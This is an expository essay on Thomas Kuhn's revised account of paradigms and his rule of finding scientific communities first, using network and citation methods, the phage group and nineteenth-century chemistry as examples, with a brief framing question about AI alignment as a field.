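# Kuhn's rule of finding scientific communities before their paradigms, and whether AI alignment is a field of several schools

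## What Kuhn meant by a paradigm, and the circle in his first definition

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) trained as a physicist, then became a historian and later a philosopher of science. He is best known for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962). In it he argued that for long periods scientists take the foundations of their field for granted and work out the details, until a revolution replaces those foundations, and that a science therefore does not grow simply by adding one finding to the next. Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for what scientists in a field share between revolutions.

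AI alignment is the field of research on how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Its researchers often call it "preparadigmatic", meaning that it has no agreed paradigm yet. Whether that description fits depends on what a paradigm is and who would have to share it, and Kuhn changed his account of both between 1962 and 1969.

Kuhn came to the idea of a paradigm through working among social scientists at a research centre in 1958–59. He noticed how often they disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers to such questions, yet they seldom argued about them. He concluded that they avoided the argument because they all accepted a stock of past achievements, which gave them, for a time, both model problems and model solutions. So the idea was sociological from the start, meant to explain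 why some groups of researchers quarrel over fundamentals and others don't.

### Normal science and its puzzles

Kuhn calls settled research *normal science*. It rests on one or more past achievements that a particular scientific community accepts, for a time, as the foundation for its further work. His examples include Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry*. An achievement can serve as this foundation if it is new enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do.

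A paradigm leaves scientists with *puzzles* to solve, and Kuhn meant the comparison with jigsaws and crosswords seriously. In the chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, he says a puzzle must have an assured solution and rules that limit both what counts as a solution and how one may reach it. Pieces mixed at random from two jigsaw boxes probably don't make a puzzle, since they may have no solution. Finding a cure for cancer may not be a puzzle for the same reason, however much people want one. A child who arranges the pieces of a jigsaw into a prettier picture than the one on the box hasn't solved the puzzle, because that breaks the rules.

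Eighteenth-century astronomers faced a puzzle of this sort when they repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances, which in Kuhn's view would have defined a new puzzle rather than solved the old one. The rest kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it. "Assured" can only mean that the community was confident, since nobody before 1750 had proved that Newton's laws would yield the right motion. While a community has such confidence, it blames a failure on the scientist rather than the theory.

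### From rival schools to one consensus

Kuhn's fullest example of a field without a shared paradigm is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, which had almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some experimenters took attraction and the charge produced by rubbing as the basic phenomena, and treated repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound. Others considered attraction and repulsion equally basic. Both groups had trouble explaining conduction. A third group, who thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, started from conduction but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

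Several believers in the fluid tried to bottle it, and their attempts led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin explained how the jar worked. Kuhn thought this was the most effective argument for Franklin's theory, even though the theory never accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. The schools then largely disappeared. Electricians no longer had to restate first principles for opponents and could spend their time on narrow, exact experiments, often with equipment they had designed for the purpose.

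Kuhn thought this route was typical of the sciences, with exceptions such as mathematics and astronomy, whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory. He left open which parts of social science had followed it at all. He called the stage of competing schools the "pre-paradigm" period, but dropped the label after granting that the schools have paradigms too.

### Exemplar and disciplinary matrix

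In the story of the electricians, "paradigm" could already mean either Franklin's explanation of the jar, which is a single solved problem, or the whole outlook that electricians shared afterwards. Readers complained about this ambiguity. Margaret Masterman counted at least twenty-one senses of the word in Kuhn's book, including a myth, a textbook and a machine-tool factory. Her essay appears in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970). Kuhn, who gave the count as twenty-two, attributed most of the variety to loose style. For example, his book sometimes calls Newton's laws a paradigm and sometimes part of one. After setting such slips aside, he still found two different meanings, and he gave each a separate name.

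An *exemplar* is a concrete solved problem that a community uses as a model for solving further ones. A *disciplinary matrix* is everything the members of a community share that explains why they communicate so easily and agree so widely in their professional judgments. Kuhn lists four components of it, without claiming that the list is complete:

- formulas that members use without argument, such as *f = ma*;
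- models, such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls;
- values, such as a preference for accurate numerical predictions;
- exemplars.

An exemplar is therefore one part of a matrix, though for Kuhn it was the part that philosophers had most neglected.

The physics of falling and swinging bodies shows why he thought so. Every student of mechanics learns that force equals mass times acceleration, *f = ma*, but can't do much with that alone, because the formula takes different forms in different problems. For a body in free fall it becomes *mg = m d²s/dt²*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *s* the distance fallen. For a simple pendulum, a small weight on a thread of length *l* at an angle *θ* to the vertical, it becomes *mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²*. Kuhn argues in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* that physicists have few rules for getting from the general formula to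 the special ones. Students read the chapter, believe they have understood it, and then get stuck on the exercises at the end until they see that a new problem is like one they have already solved.

Scientists worked this way before Newton's formula existed. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb a second slope, however steep, to the height it started from, and he learned to see the ball as like the bob of a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then took up a harder problem, the timing of a solid body that swings from a pivot. He imagined the body as many of Galileo's small pendulums tied together, with the ties cut in mid-swing. Each piece would fly up to its own height, but their common centre of gravity would rise only to the height from which it had fallen. This determines the length of the simple pendulum that keeps time with the body. In modern notation,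 if the pieces have masses *m* at distances *r* from the pivot, that length is Σ*mr*² / Σ*mr*. For a uniform rod hung by one end, it is two-thirds of the rod's length.

Huygens used one general principle here, about the centre of gravity, and no law of force. He did the rest by treating the new problem as a version of one Galileo had already solved. Galileo's solution is the exemplar. The disciplinary matrix of the people who worked on such problems would contain that solution, the principle, their picture of what bodies are made of, and their standards for a good result.

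The two senses can give different answers about whether a group of scientists shares a paradigm. Solid-state physicists and field theorists all accept the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and share many values. But they have only the equation's elementary applications in common, so past a certain point in their training they share few exemplars. This leaves open whether they have the same paradigm and whether they are one community.

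### The circle

Kuhn's 1962 book defined a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community share, and a scientific community as people who share a paradigm. Kuhn later wrote that both statements can be defended as generalisations about scientists, but that the book also used them as definitions, and that the resulting circle had "at least a few vicious consequences".

If "the members of a community share a paradigm" is a generalisation, it could be false, because a historian might identify a community by some other means and find that its members have no model solution in common. If it is a definition, no historian could find such a case, because people without a shared paradigm would not count as a community.

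In an invented case, two groups of researchers study how cracks spread through glass. All of them accept the same textbook formula and admire the same early experiment. The northern group models its work on a celebrated calculation of the energy that a growing crack releases, while the southern group models its work on a celebrated computer simulation of the glass, atom by atom. Each group reads only some of the other's papers. Are they one community or two?

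By the 1962 definition, the researchers are one community if they share a paradigm, but what they share depends on which researchers are included. A list for all of them contains the formula and the early experiment. Everybody who accepts those two things is already in the group, so the group and the list fit each other, and there is one community with one paradigm. A list for the northerners alone also contains the energy calculation. Everybody who accepts this longer list is a northerner, so the group and the list fit again. The same holds for the southerners and their simulation. The definition fits all of these groupings and gives no way to choose among them. It is circular because deciding whether there is one community or two requires counting the paradigms, which can't be done until the communities have been identified.

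The choice affects how we interpret criticism between the groups. Suppose a northerner attacks the simulations in print. If the groups form one community, the attack is a dispute among colleagues. If they are two communities with incompatible views of the same subject, it is a dispute between schools, and the study of cracks has not reached a consensus. If the northerners want to understand the strength of windows and the southerners the behaviour of atoms, the attack may be little more than a misunderstanding between neighbouring fields.

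The circular definition also weakens Kuhn's larger historical claim that the practitioners of a mature science broadly agree on fundamentals. If a critic finds a long and bitter disagreement over fundamentals in some mature science, a defender of Kuhn can always reply that the disputants belonged to different communities, and under the circular definition the disagreement itself is proof that they did. No evidence can then count against Kuhn's claim, so the claim isn't worth much.

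Kuhn remarked that not every circle is vicious, and this one causes little difficulty in easy cases. Anyone can tell organic chemists from radio astronomers without a theory of paradigms. The circle becomes a problem when the borders between groups are in doubt, as they usually are in a young field.

### Three texts of repair

Kuhn made the repair in three texts that he wrote at about the same time and that overlap a good deal. The Postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, dated 1969, is the most useful of the three on communities. He first wrote it for a Japanese translation, at the suggestion of his former student Shigeru Nakayama, and it appeared in English with the second edition of 1970. "Reflections on my Critics" answers papers that grew out of a July 1965 colloquium in London. He finished it in 1969, and it came out the next year in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume. "Second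 Thoughts on Paradigms" contains the longest argument about exemplars, and in the "Reflections" Kuhn refers readers to it for the details and the evidence. He expected it to be published in 1970 or 1971, but the book that contains it came out only in 1974, so its publication date makes it seem a later stage in his thinking than it was.

In the Postscript, Kuhn names two critics whose objections to his first account of paradigms he found particularly cogent. One is the philosopher Dudley Shapere, who reviewed the book in 1964. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Shapere stressed the relativist implications of Kuhn's ideas, and his review set the context for much of the later philosophical discussion. Kindi reports in *Kuhn's Paradigms* that Shapere also found the term "paradigm" mysterious, vague and ambiguous.

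Masterman, the other critic, supported Kuhn. She sorted her twenty-one senses of "paradigm" into metaphysical, sociological and "construct" paradigms (such as textbooks and instruments), and complained that philosophers had attacked only the metaphysical ones. She valued the idea for its concreteness, arguing that people can solve puzzles with a paradigm before they have any theory to apply. Kuhn wrote in the "Reflections" that no aspect of his view had developed more since the book than his treatment of paradigms, and that her paper had helped.

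Kuhn proposes the same remedy for the circle in all three texts. One should first find the community, using evidence that doesn't refer to its paradigm, and only then ask what its members share.

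## Finding a community before looking for its paradigm

In the Postscript, Kuhn wrote that a new version of his book would follow this community-first rule and open with the community structure of science. He had no tested method for finding the communities. He noted that most working scientists can say at once which specialties they belong to, and he assumed that someone would find a more systematic way to identify the communities.

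### The marks of a community

Kuhn describes a scientific community as the practitioners of a specialty. They have had similar educations, read the same technical literature, and drawn many of the same lessons from it. They see themselves, and outsiders see them, as the people responsible for a set of shared goals, including training their successors. They communicate fairly fully with one another and reach fairly unanimous professional judgments. Communication with other groups is harder, often goes wrong, and can reveal unsuspected disagreements. Kuhn adds in the "Reflections" that science is the only field in which each community is its own exclusive audience and judge.

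An outsider could check a community's degrees and reading lists, which are more or less public, but only someone who can follow its members' judgments can tell whether they are unanimous.

Subject matter can be a misleading guide to scientific communities, though it looks easier to use than any of these. *T.S. Kuhn: From Revolutionary to Social Democrat* suggests picking out a community by what it investigates, such as the behaviour of bees or the large-scale evolution of the universe. That may work for bees, but Kuhn thought his own book had gone wrong by treating "heat" or "electricity" as the name of a community because it was the name of a topic. He says there was no physics community before the middle of the nineteenth century, when parts of two older communities, mathematics and natural philosophy, merged to form one. For long periods, heat was not the special province of any single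 community. A historian who collected everyone who wrote about heat in those periods, and then found no paradigm common to them all, would have learned very little, since they had never been a group.

Communities exist at several levels, and the evidence changes on the way down:

| Level | Kuhn's examples | Evidence of membership |
|---|---|---|
| All natural scientists | | |
| Main professions | physicists, chemists, astronomers, zoologists | highest degree, professional societies, journals read |
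| Major subgroups | organic chemists, solid-state physicists, radio astronomers | much the same |
| Specialists' groups | the phage group | special conferences and summer institutes, drafts sent round before publication, correspondence, links among citations |

Groups at the bottom level typically have about a hundred members, sometimes far fewer. Kuhn thought that a revolution could take place in a community of fewer than twenty-five people without seeming revolutionary to anyone outside it. These small groups matter most to his theory because he regards them as the units that produce scientific knowledge. In the "Reflections" Kuhn argues that nobody can say whether a discovery was revolutionary without first asking for whom. The discovery of oxygen, for example, was a revolution for chemists, while most mathematical astronomers just learned that there was one more gas.

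### The phage group

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. In the early 1940s a few researchers in the United States began using them as a very simple system for studying heredity. Max Delbrück had trained as a physicist, Salvador Luria as a physician and Alfred Hershey as a bacteriologist, so a search for people with the same doctorate would have missed the group. Its members were connected by a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island, which Delbrück started in 1945, and by an agreement to concentrate on the same few strains so that laboratories could compare results. Delbrück, Hershey and Luria won a Nobel Prize in 1969, which is also the date on Kuhn's Postscript.

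Kuhn asks how an outsider would have found the group before it was famous. He answers that the outsider would have to look at who attended the summer institutes, who received unpublished papers, and who wrote to or cited whom. He is confident that sociologists could do this, at least for recent science.

At the time, Kuhn had little work on the subject to cite. His footnote lists five items, including a doctoral thesis and a conference paper. The sociologist Diana Crane (1989) recalled in *How Scientists Communicate* that American sociologists took little interest in science in the late 1960s.

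The conference paper, by the sociologist Nicholas Mullins, was about the phage group itself. He published a fuller account as *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972). He mapped several kinds of tie between scientists: who talked to whom, who wrote papers together, who worked in the same place, and who had trained whom. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, Mullins began with the phage group and then reworked the older idea of an "invisible college" within a Kuhnian framework. That makes his work slightly awkward evidence for Kuhn, because a sociologist who already expects specialties to grow up around paradigms may not be neutral about which ties to count.

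According to the same glossary, a successful cluster tends to disperse because it can't stay at one institution once its students succeed in their own right. Most groups never reach this stage, and the ones that reach it have a research programme. So a historian who looks for a tight cluster at one place may find the group in an early year and miss it ten years later, when it is stronger.

### What Price, Beaver and Crane found

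Derek Price, a historian of science, had revived the phrase "invisible college" for scientists who keep in touch across institutions without a formal body. He and Donald Beaver had unusually good material for studying one, because in 1961 the US National Institutes of Health began to circulate unpublished papers among biologists through Information Exchange Groups. The scheme attracted over 3,600 participants and produced more than 2,500 documents, as Cobb (2017) recounts in *The Prehistory of Biology Preprints*. It effectively ended in 1967, after journals refused to publish papers already circulated this way.

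Price and Beaver studied who wrote papers with whom in one of these groups. They found a small core of very active scientists surrounded by a large, shifting population of collaborators. Few records of membership are as exact as a distribution list of this kind, but it doesn't settle who belongs to the community in Kuhn's sense. Someone who helps with one paper and then moves on is hardly responsible for the field's goals or for training its next generation.

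Crane's 1969 article *Social Structure in a Group of Scientists*, which Kuhn cites, tested whether invisible colleges exist by asking scientists directly about their ties. The respondents had all published in one research area, but they named scientists who had never published in it as often as scientists who had. When Crane traced indirect ties as well as direct ones, she found that a tie to at least one highly productive scientist was enough to bring less productive ones into a large network of communication and influence. She compared the result to a "social circle", a group with no sharp boundary whose members associate more with each other than with outsiders. Her later book covered 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, according to Quality Research International.

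This supports Kuhn's claim that such groups exist more than it supports his account of their borders. He expected the most able scientists to belong to several communities, which could explain many of the outside ties. But he also said that communication within a community is relatively full, and many people in Crane's network were connected only through someone prolific they all knew. They may never have read each other's work.

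Later writers also complained, according to Quality Research International's entry on invisible colleges, that researchers studying these colleges tacitly assumed a science needs one to grow fast, and therefore that any fast-growing science must have one. Anybody who reasons this way presumes the group exists instead of looking for it, which is close to the mistake Kuhn was trying to correct in his own book.

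The historian L. Pearce Williams, writing in the 1970 volume that contains Kuhn's "Reflections", doubted that sociology was the right approach. He said that nobody had yet carried out the sociological study that Kuhn's theory needed, and that it was unclear how anyone should. He asked whether the opinion of Peter Debye, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, should count the same as that of someone who measures nuclear cross-sections accurately. Williams also warned against trusting the published record. Michael Faraday's papers on electricity in the 1830s read like a model of normal science, with each step following from the last, but his diary, notes and letters show that he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821.

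The Faraday case is mainly evidence against the second half of Kuhn's procedure, looking for the community's paradigm, because it shows that publications can hide what a scientist is committed to. Faraday's letters would still be excellent evidence of whom he worked and argued with, and letters are on Kuhn's list.

### Finding groups in citations

Citations are now much easier to collect than letters or distribution lists. Kuhn already cited M. M. Kessler's work on *bibliographic coupling*, which links two papers that cite the same earlier work. The strength of the link is the number of references they share. If paper A cites works 1, 2 and 3, and paper B cites works 2, 3 and 4, the strength is two.

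*Co-citation*, which Henry Small proposed in 1973, links the older works instead. Works 2 and 3 have a co-citation count of two here, because two papers, A and B, cite both. Both measures can be computed from a matrix *C* that has a row for each citing paper and a column for each cited work, with a 1 where the paper cites the work and a 0 elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries of *CCᵀ* are the coupling strengths, and those of *CᵀC* are the co-citation counts.

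The difference matters for a young field because a historian can use coupling to map work that appeared last month. The coupling between two papers is fixed once both are published, whereas co-citation counts build up only as later authors write, and shift when those authors change their minds about which older works matter. Neither measure shows agreement, since citing a paper to refute it creates the same link as citing it to follow it.

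To get from papers to people, an analyst can link researchers whose papers share enough references, or who write together or exchange drafts. This produces a network, which somebody still has to divide into groups. Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan proposed a widely used score for such divisions in 2004, called *modularity*. It rewards a division for the links that fall inside its groups and subtracts the number that would fall there by chance. With an adjustable weight γ, which other researchers added later, the score is

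*Q* = Σ [ *L_c*/*m* − γ(*d_c*/2*m*)² ],

with one term for each group *c*. Here *m* is the number of links in the whole network, *L_c* is the number inside group *c*, and *d_c* is the sum of its members' links. The fraction (*d_c*/2*m*)² is roughly the share of all links that would fall inside the group if somebody cut every link in half and rejoined the halves at random. The weight γ is called the resolution. A high value penalises large groups, so it favours divisions into many small ones.

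Six of the imagined researchers who study cracks in glass can serve as an example: three northerners, who admire the energy calculation, and three southerners, who admire the simulation. Within each trio everybody exchanges drafts with everybody else, and one northerner also exchanges drafts with one southerner. The network is two triangles joined by a single link, with seven links in all. Each triangle has three links inside it. Two of its members have two links each and the third has three, so *d_c* is 7.

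Treated as two groups, the six researchers score

*Q* = 2 × [3/7 − γ(7/14)²] = 6/7 − γ/2.

Treated as one group, they score

*Q* = 7/7 − γ(14/14)² = 1 − γ.

At γ = 1, the usual setting, two groups score 5/14, or about 0.36, and one group scores 0, so the method finds two communities. The scores are equal at γ = 2/7, and below that value the single group scores higher. At γ = 0.2, for instance, it scores 0.80 against 0.76. Above γ = 7/3 the triangles themselves split, and the best division puts each of the two researchers who connect them in a group of one.

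So the number of communities depends partly on the analyst's choice of resolution, but it isn't arbitrary. A division into two groups scores best at every setting between about 0.29 and 2.33, and an analyst who reports that range tells readers something about the network. A division that scores best only within a narrow range deserves much less trust.

The size of the map also affects which groups the method finds. Merging two groups raises the score whenever the number of links between them exceeds γ*d*₁*d*₂/(2*m*), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two groups' sums of links and *m* is the number of links on the whole map. For the two triangles at γ = 1, this threshold is 49/(2*m*), which drops below 1, the number of links between them, once *m* reaches 25. If the analyst adds a few other researchers who have eighteen links among themselves and none to the six, merging the northerners and southerners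 now raises the score, although nothing about them has changed. Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy described this effect in 2007 as a resolution limit. Because of it, the method can miss a small specialty on a map of all science but find it on a map of only the nearby research, and the same holds for citation maps of AI research.

Modularity in this form also puts each researcher in one group, whereas Kuhn expected the most able scientists to belong to several. Other methods allow groups to overlap, but they also have settings to choose.

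Choosing the resolution, γ, too late can undermine the community-first rule. An analyst who wants every community to agree about fundamentals can raise γ until the groups are small enough to do so. No evidence could then count against Kuhn's claim that mature communities largely agree, just as under the circular definition. The analyst can avoid this by choosing a value of γ, or a range of values, before finding out what anybody in the network believes.

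### Does the observer have to know what a paradigm is?

Masterman raised a difficulty that better maps would not remove. If a paradigm is an established achievement, she asked, how do scientists in a new field find out that what they are following will become one, unless they already know that they are following a paradigm? She allowed that close observation of new sciences might break this circle in practice, since an observer could see paradigms forming. But the observer would still have to recognise them as paradigms, which seems to require already knowing, in some non-sociological sense, what a paradigm is.

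She is right that the observer needs the general idea of a paradigm beforehand. This does little to weaken the rule, which forbids only using a particular group's paradigm to decide who belongs to that group. A naturalist has to know what a nest is to look for one, but can follow a flock of unfamiliar birds without knowing what their nests are like.

The rule needs a definition of "paradigm" that refers back to the community and stops there. Kuhn's notion of an exemplar provides one, because an exemplar is always some community's model solution. Evidence such as conferences, correspondence and training identifies a community without reference to exemplars, so the definitions are not circular.

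Masterman's own proposal is similar. She thought that a new science starts from a trick, an embryonic technique or a picture, together with the insight that it applies in the field, and that the recognised achievement nearly always comes long afterwards. In a passage she quotes from his 1962 book, Kuhn directs historians to the standard illustrations that recur in a specialty's textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises. This is workable for a mature science, but a new one may have no textbooks, and an observer who lists its tricks can't yet say which of them later researchers will copy. This part of her objection holds, and it limits how confidently anyone can name the exemplars of a young field, but it gives no reason to look for them before looking for the community.

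The observer also needs to understand the science. Kuhn points out that a sociologist or linguist who hears a community use *f = ma* without dispute has learned very little about what the members mean by it or how they apply it.

Even an observer who follows the science may be unable to tell which of several commitments a community's members have. Kuhn gives the case of a community that accepts Ohm's law, by which current equals voltage divided by resistance. One philosopher might conclude that its members define resistance as voltage divided by current, while another might conclude that resistance is whatever they measure with a separate instrument, the Wheatstone bridge. Both accounts can fit everything the members have done so far. They differ if an experimenter applies higher voltages than ever before and finds that the ratio of voltage to current changes. On the first account resistance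 has changed and the law can't fail, because it is true by definition, whereas on the second the law has failed. The two accounts would therefore lead researchers to do different work. Kuhn concluded that an observer should be very wary of attributing rules to a community just because they fit its past behaviour. He preferred to ask which solved problems its members had learned from.

### Traces of the paradigm in the evidence

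Another objection is that the features that identify a community may result from its paradigm. Kuhn says that members have had similar training, but on his own account scientific training consists largely of working through exemplars. For example, he would identify the phage group partly by attendance at the Cold Spring Harbor summer course, where newcomers also learned the group's way of working. Sorting scientists by their training may therefore be a roundabout way of sorting them by paradigm.

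To some extent it probably is. But a definition that guarantees its own result is different from evidence that is merely connected with what it is evidence for. In 1976 many people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia fell ill with pneumonia. Investigators decided who counted as a case by symptoms and by who had been where, and months later they isolated the bacterium that had caused those symptoms. The investigation wasn't circular, because the patients could have turned out to have no microbe in common.

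The community-first rule can lead to the same kind of disappointment. Historians can identify the chemists of the first half of the nineteenth century by ordinary professional marks. Kuhn says these chemists had adopted several fundamental tools from John Dalton's atomic theory, such as the law that elements combine in constant proportions by weight, but still disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. He concludes that belief in atoms was not required for membership in the community. Under his 1962 definition, a historian could just as well have counted believers and doubters as two communities, each with its own paradigm.

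Kuhn's last mark, unanimous judgment, is harder to defend. In his second step, the historian asks what the members share that explains their full communication and their unanimity. A historian who has already used unanimity to choose the members can't then report it as a discovery, and a group selected for agreeing will seem to support Kuhn however scientists in general behave. The historian can avoid this by leaving unanimity out of the first step, as Kuhn's own lists of evidence already do. Those lists include, at one level or another, degrees, societies, journals, conferences, drafts, correspondence and citations. He mentions agreement only in his general description of what a community is like.

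Citation evidence calls for similar care. If an analyst uses co-citation to define a group as everyone who cites the same few older works, and then concludes that those works are the group's exemplars, the method guaranteed the conclusion. The analyst would learn more by finding the group through meetings, supervision and exchanged drafts, and then reading its members' papers to see which earlier solutions they adapt to new problems. Even then, the two bodies of evidence won't be fully independent, because people who trained together will remember the same exercises. A better test is whether they still model their research on those exercises twenty years later, since that could easily turn out either way.

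### Communities that share a language

In the Postscript, Kuhn suggests treating people with incommensurable viewpoints as members of different language communities, with problems of translation between them. His later work relied increasingly on this idea. He came to call two theories incommensurable when no common language exists into which both could be fully translated. Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019) reproduces a passage that explains why he thought this happens. At least in scientific languages, many terms have to be learned in clusters and can't be defined one at a time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922–1996)* describes his later thinking as a move from a historical to an evolutionary philosophy of science. He compared the appearance of a new specialty to that of a new species, and thought that differences in vocabulary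 might keep specialties apart much as barriers to breeding keep species apart. On this view, the members of a community share a *lexicon*, a structured vocabulary for the things they study.

Defining a community by its shared lexicon would bring back the circularity. Students learn "force" and "mass" together, by applying Newton's second law to slopes and pendulums. Anyone who shares the lexicon has therefore absorbed many of the exemplars too, and a historian who identified the community by its lexicon would be identifying it by a large part of its paradigm.

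The claim fits the rule well if it is treated as something to test. A historian can find two groups through their training and correspondence, then check whether they use their shared words the same way. Suppose the northerners and southerners both write about the "strength" of glass. The northerners mean the load at which a pane breaks, while the southerners mean the force needed to pull two atoms apart. Repeated confusion over that word, in letters or referees' reports, would be evidence of a border between the groups. But the historian would need to understand both meanings to recognize the confusion, and might otherwise take it for an ordinary disagreement about glass.

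## Telling rival schools from separate specialties

Once a historian has found two groups of researchers who seldom talk to each other, the next step is to find out whether they hold incompatible views of one subject or work on different subjects. Kuhn calls them *schools* only in the first case. He says a scientific community ordinarily has its own subject, which makes it a separate specialty, and that schools are much rarer in the sciences than in other fields. Schools always compete, and the competition usually ends quickly.

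Schools must share a subject and disagree about it. Two teams that observe the same comet with different telescopes share a subject but don't disagree about it. Economists and anthropologists may hold opposite views of human nature, but they aren't rivals if the economists are explaining prices and the anthropologists are explaining kinship.

### Why silence is poor evidence of rivalry

In 2010 the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman used modularity to find communities in citation networks, assuming that a lack of citations implied disagreement. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark doubted this assumption in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012). They noted that some citations are hostile, and showed that marking even a small proportion as hostile can change which communities the method finds. They argued that without such marks the method finds specialised subfields rather than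 contending groups. This fits *A new approach for detecting scientific specialties from raw cocitation networks* (2008), where the groups matched what the researchers would intuitively recognise as specialties.

The imagined researchers who study cracks in glass show how hostile citations can mislead. Suppose that the three northerners and the three southerners fall out. Everybody now cites the other two members of their own trio with approval and attacks all three members of the other trio in print. If every citation counts as an ordinary link, the network has all fifteen possible links, six friendly and nine hostile. At the usual resolution, γ = 1, two groups score

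*Q* = 2 × [3/15 − (15/30)²] = −0.1,

while a single group scores 0, so the method puts the six enemies in one community. If the analyst leaves out the hostile links, two groups score

*Q* = 2 × [3/6 − (6/12)²] = 0.5,

and the single group still scores 0. Rivals who argue constantly can therefore look like one community, and neighbours who ignore each other like two. Marking the hostile citations helps, but somebody has to read them and decide which they are, and anyone expert enough to do so may already have an opinion about who the rivals are.

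### A paradigm governs people before it governs a subject

A historian who asks whether two groups share a subject has to distinguish subjects from groups, which Kuhn failed to do in 1962. His colleagues in history repeatedly told him that a subject name, such as heat or electricity, usually doesn't correspond to a single community.

Kuhn concluded that a paradigm belongs first to the people who practise a science, and applies to a subject only through their work. Saying that a field has no paradigm could therefore mean that no group working on it has one, that several groups have different ones, or that the field is a topic that various groups study for their own purposes, as heat once was.

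Kuhn used the same idea to answer critics who said he had exaggerated how much scientists agree. They pointed out that scientists had argued about the nature of matter until quite recently. Kuhn accepted this but denied that it was a counterexample. He says that until about 1920 no community specialised in theories of matter. Many groups of specialists used these theories as tools, and different groups sometimes chose different theories and criticised one another's choices.

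The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* describes several such cases. To explain magnetism, André-Marie Ampère supposed that electric currents flow inside atoms. To explain how a charged body induces charge in another, Siméon-Denis Poisson supposed that atoms have a positive and a negative end. The chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius supposed that electrical attraction holds atoms together in compounds. Each gave atoms the properties his own problem required. Many eighteenth-century chemists professed Newton's theory of particles and forces but did not use it in the laboratory. They relied on tables of which substances combine with which, and could have changed their minds about atoms without changing their experiments.

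Kuhn's answer is plausible, but he gives little evidence for it in the Postscript. His circular definition had also made this kind of answer too easy, so a historian would have to show from training, correspondence and meetings that the people who disagreed belonged to different communities. Some disputes about matter also concerned a single problem. Poisson and Pierre-Simon Laplace both explained capillarity, the rise of liquids in narrow tubes, but they assumed incompatible laws of force between atoms. The philosopher William Whewell later pointed out that both theories fitted the phenomena equally well. Poisson and Laplace were rivals on this question, but two people with competing theories are not enough to make two schools.

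### Chemists who agreed about weights and disagreed about atoms

Kuhn's second answer was that even members of the same community need not agree about the nature of matter. How much they have to agree on depends on what they do. His example is the chemists of the first half of the nineteenth century, who used the same laws of combination but disagreed about whether atoms exist.

John Dalton published his atomic theory in 1808. He assumed that all atoms of an element have the same weight and that every particle of a compound contains the same combination of atoms. Elements should therefore combine in fixed proportions by weight, and the proportions in different compounds should be related. In modern figures, 3 grams of carbon combine with 1 gram of hydrogen to form methane, and 8 grams of oxygen combine with 1 gram of hydrogen to form water. Carbon and oxygen should therefore combine in the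 ratio 3 to 8 or some simple multiple of it. The ratio is 3 to 8 in carbon dioxide and 3 to 4 in carbon monoxide, which has exactly half as much oxygen for the same weight of carbon.

Dalton thought that only atoms could explain these regularities, and that he had done for chemistry what Newton had done for astronomy. Berzelius objected in 1815 that chemists could test nothing in Dalton's theory except the laws of proportion and a similar law about the volumes of gases. Berzelius had invented chemical formulae two years earlier, and a chemist could use them without believing in atoms. An atomist reads H₂O as two atoms of hydrogen combined with one of oxygen, but a sceptic can read it as two standard weights of hydrogen for every one of oxygen. Experiments on bulk samples fix these standard weights.

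Both kinds of chemist could use formulae to solve new problems. When chemists treated acetic acid with chlorine, they could replace its hydrogen in four ways. Three of the products were acids much like the original, with chlorine in the proportions 1 to 2 to 3, and the fourth was not an acid. The simplest formula, CH₂O, can't represent this because it has only two hydrogens. Doubling it to C₂H₄O₂ and writing that as C₂H₃O₂H, with one hydrogen set apart, makes sense of the results. Replacing one, two or all three of the hydrogens on the left gives the three acids, and replacing the one on the right gives the other compound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rewriting formulae like this became a standard and productive method in organic chemistry. This method is a good candidate for an exemplar, and chemists could share it while disagreeing about what the symbols stood for.

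Chemists did disagree about atoms. Humphry Davy and Claude-Louis Berthollet were unconvinced by Dalton, and many chemists, according to the history of science magazine Distillations, used atoms because they were convenient, "even if they held their noses". In an 1861 textbook, quoted by the historian Merz (1906), August Kekulé wrote that the laws of proportion were the only exact laws chemists had found, and that their other theoretical ideas were just probable or convenient points of view. The dispute did not divide chemists neatly into two camps, since Berzelius, who had shown how to do without atoms, went on to develop the electrical theory of them.

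A bitter disagreement about fundamentals shows that a field contains several schools only if it changes which problems people work on and which solutions they accept. The dispute over whether atoms exist seldom changed either. *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science* makes the stronger claim that Dalton's chemistry opened up no programme of experiments that chemists couldn't have pursued from the laws of proportion alone.

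Another disagreement, over atomic weights and formulae, affected chemists' daily work much more. They could measure that 1 gram of hydrogen combines with 8 grams of oxygen, but this doesn't determine the formula of water. If water is HO, as Dalton thought, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, and if it is H₂O, 16 times as much. Chemists therefore needed the formula to work out the atomic weights, and vice versa. Hasok Chang (2012), in *HO or H2O?*, points out that anyone can take a consistent set of formulae, halve the atomic weight of one element and double its number in every formula, and the set will still be consistent. With oxygen at 8 instead of 16, water becomes H₂O₂ and carbon dioxide CO₄. Chemists did not agree on H₂O until after the middle of the century.

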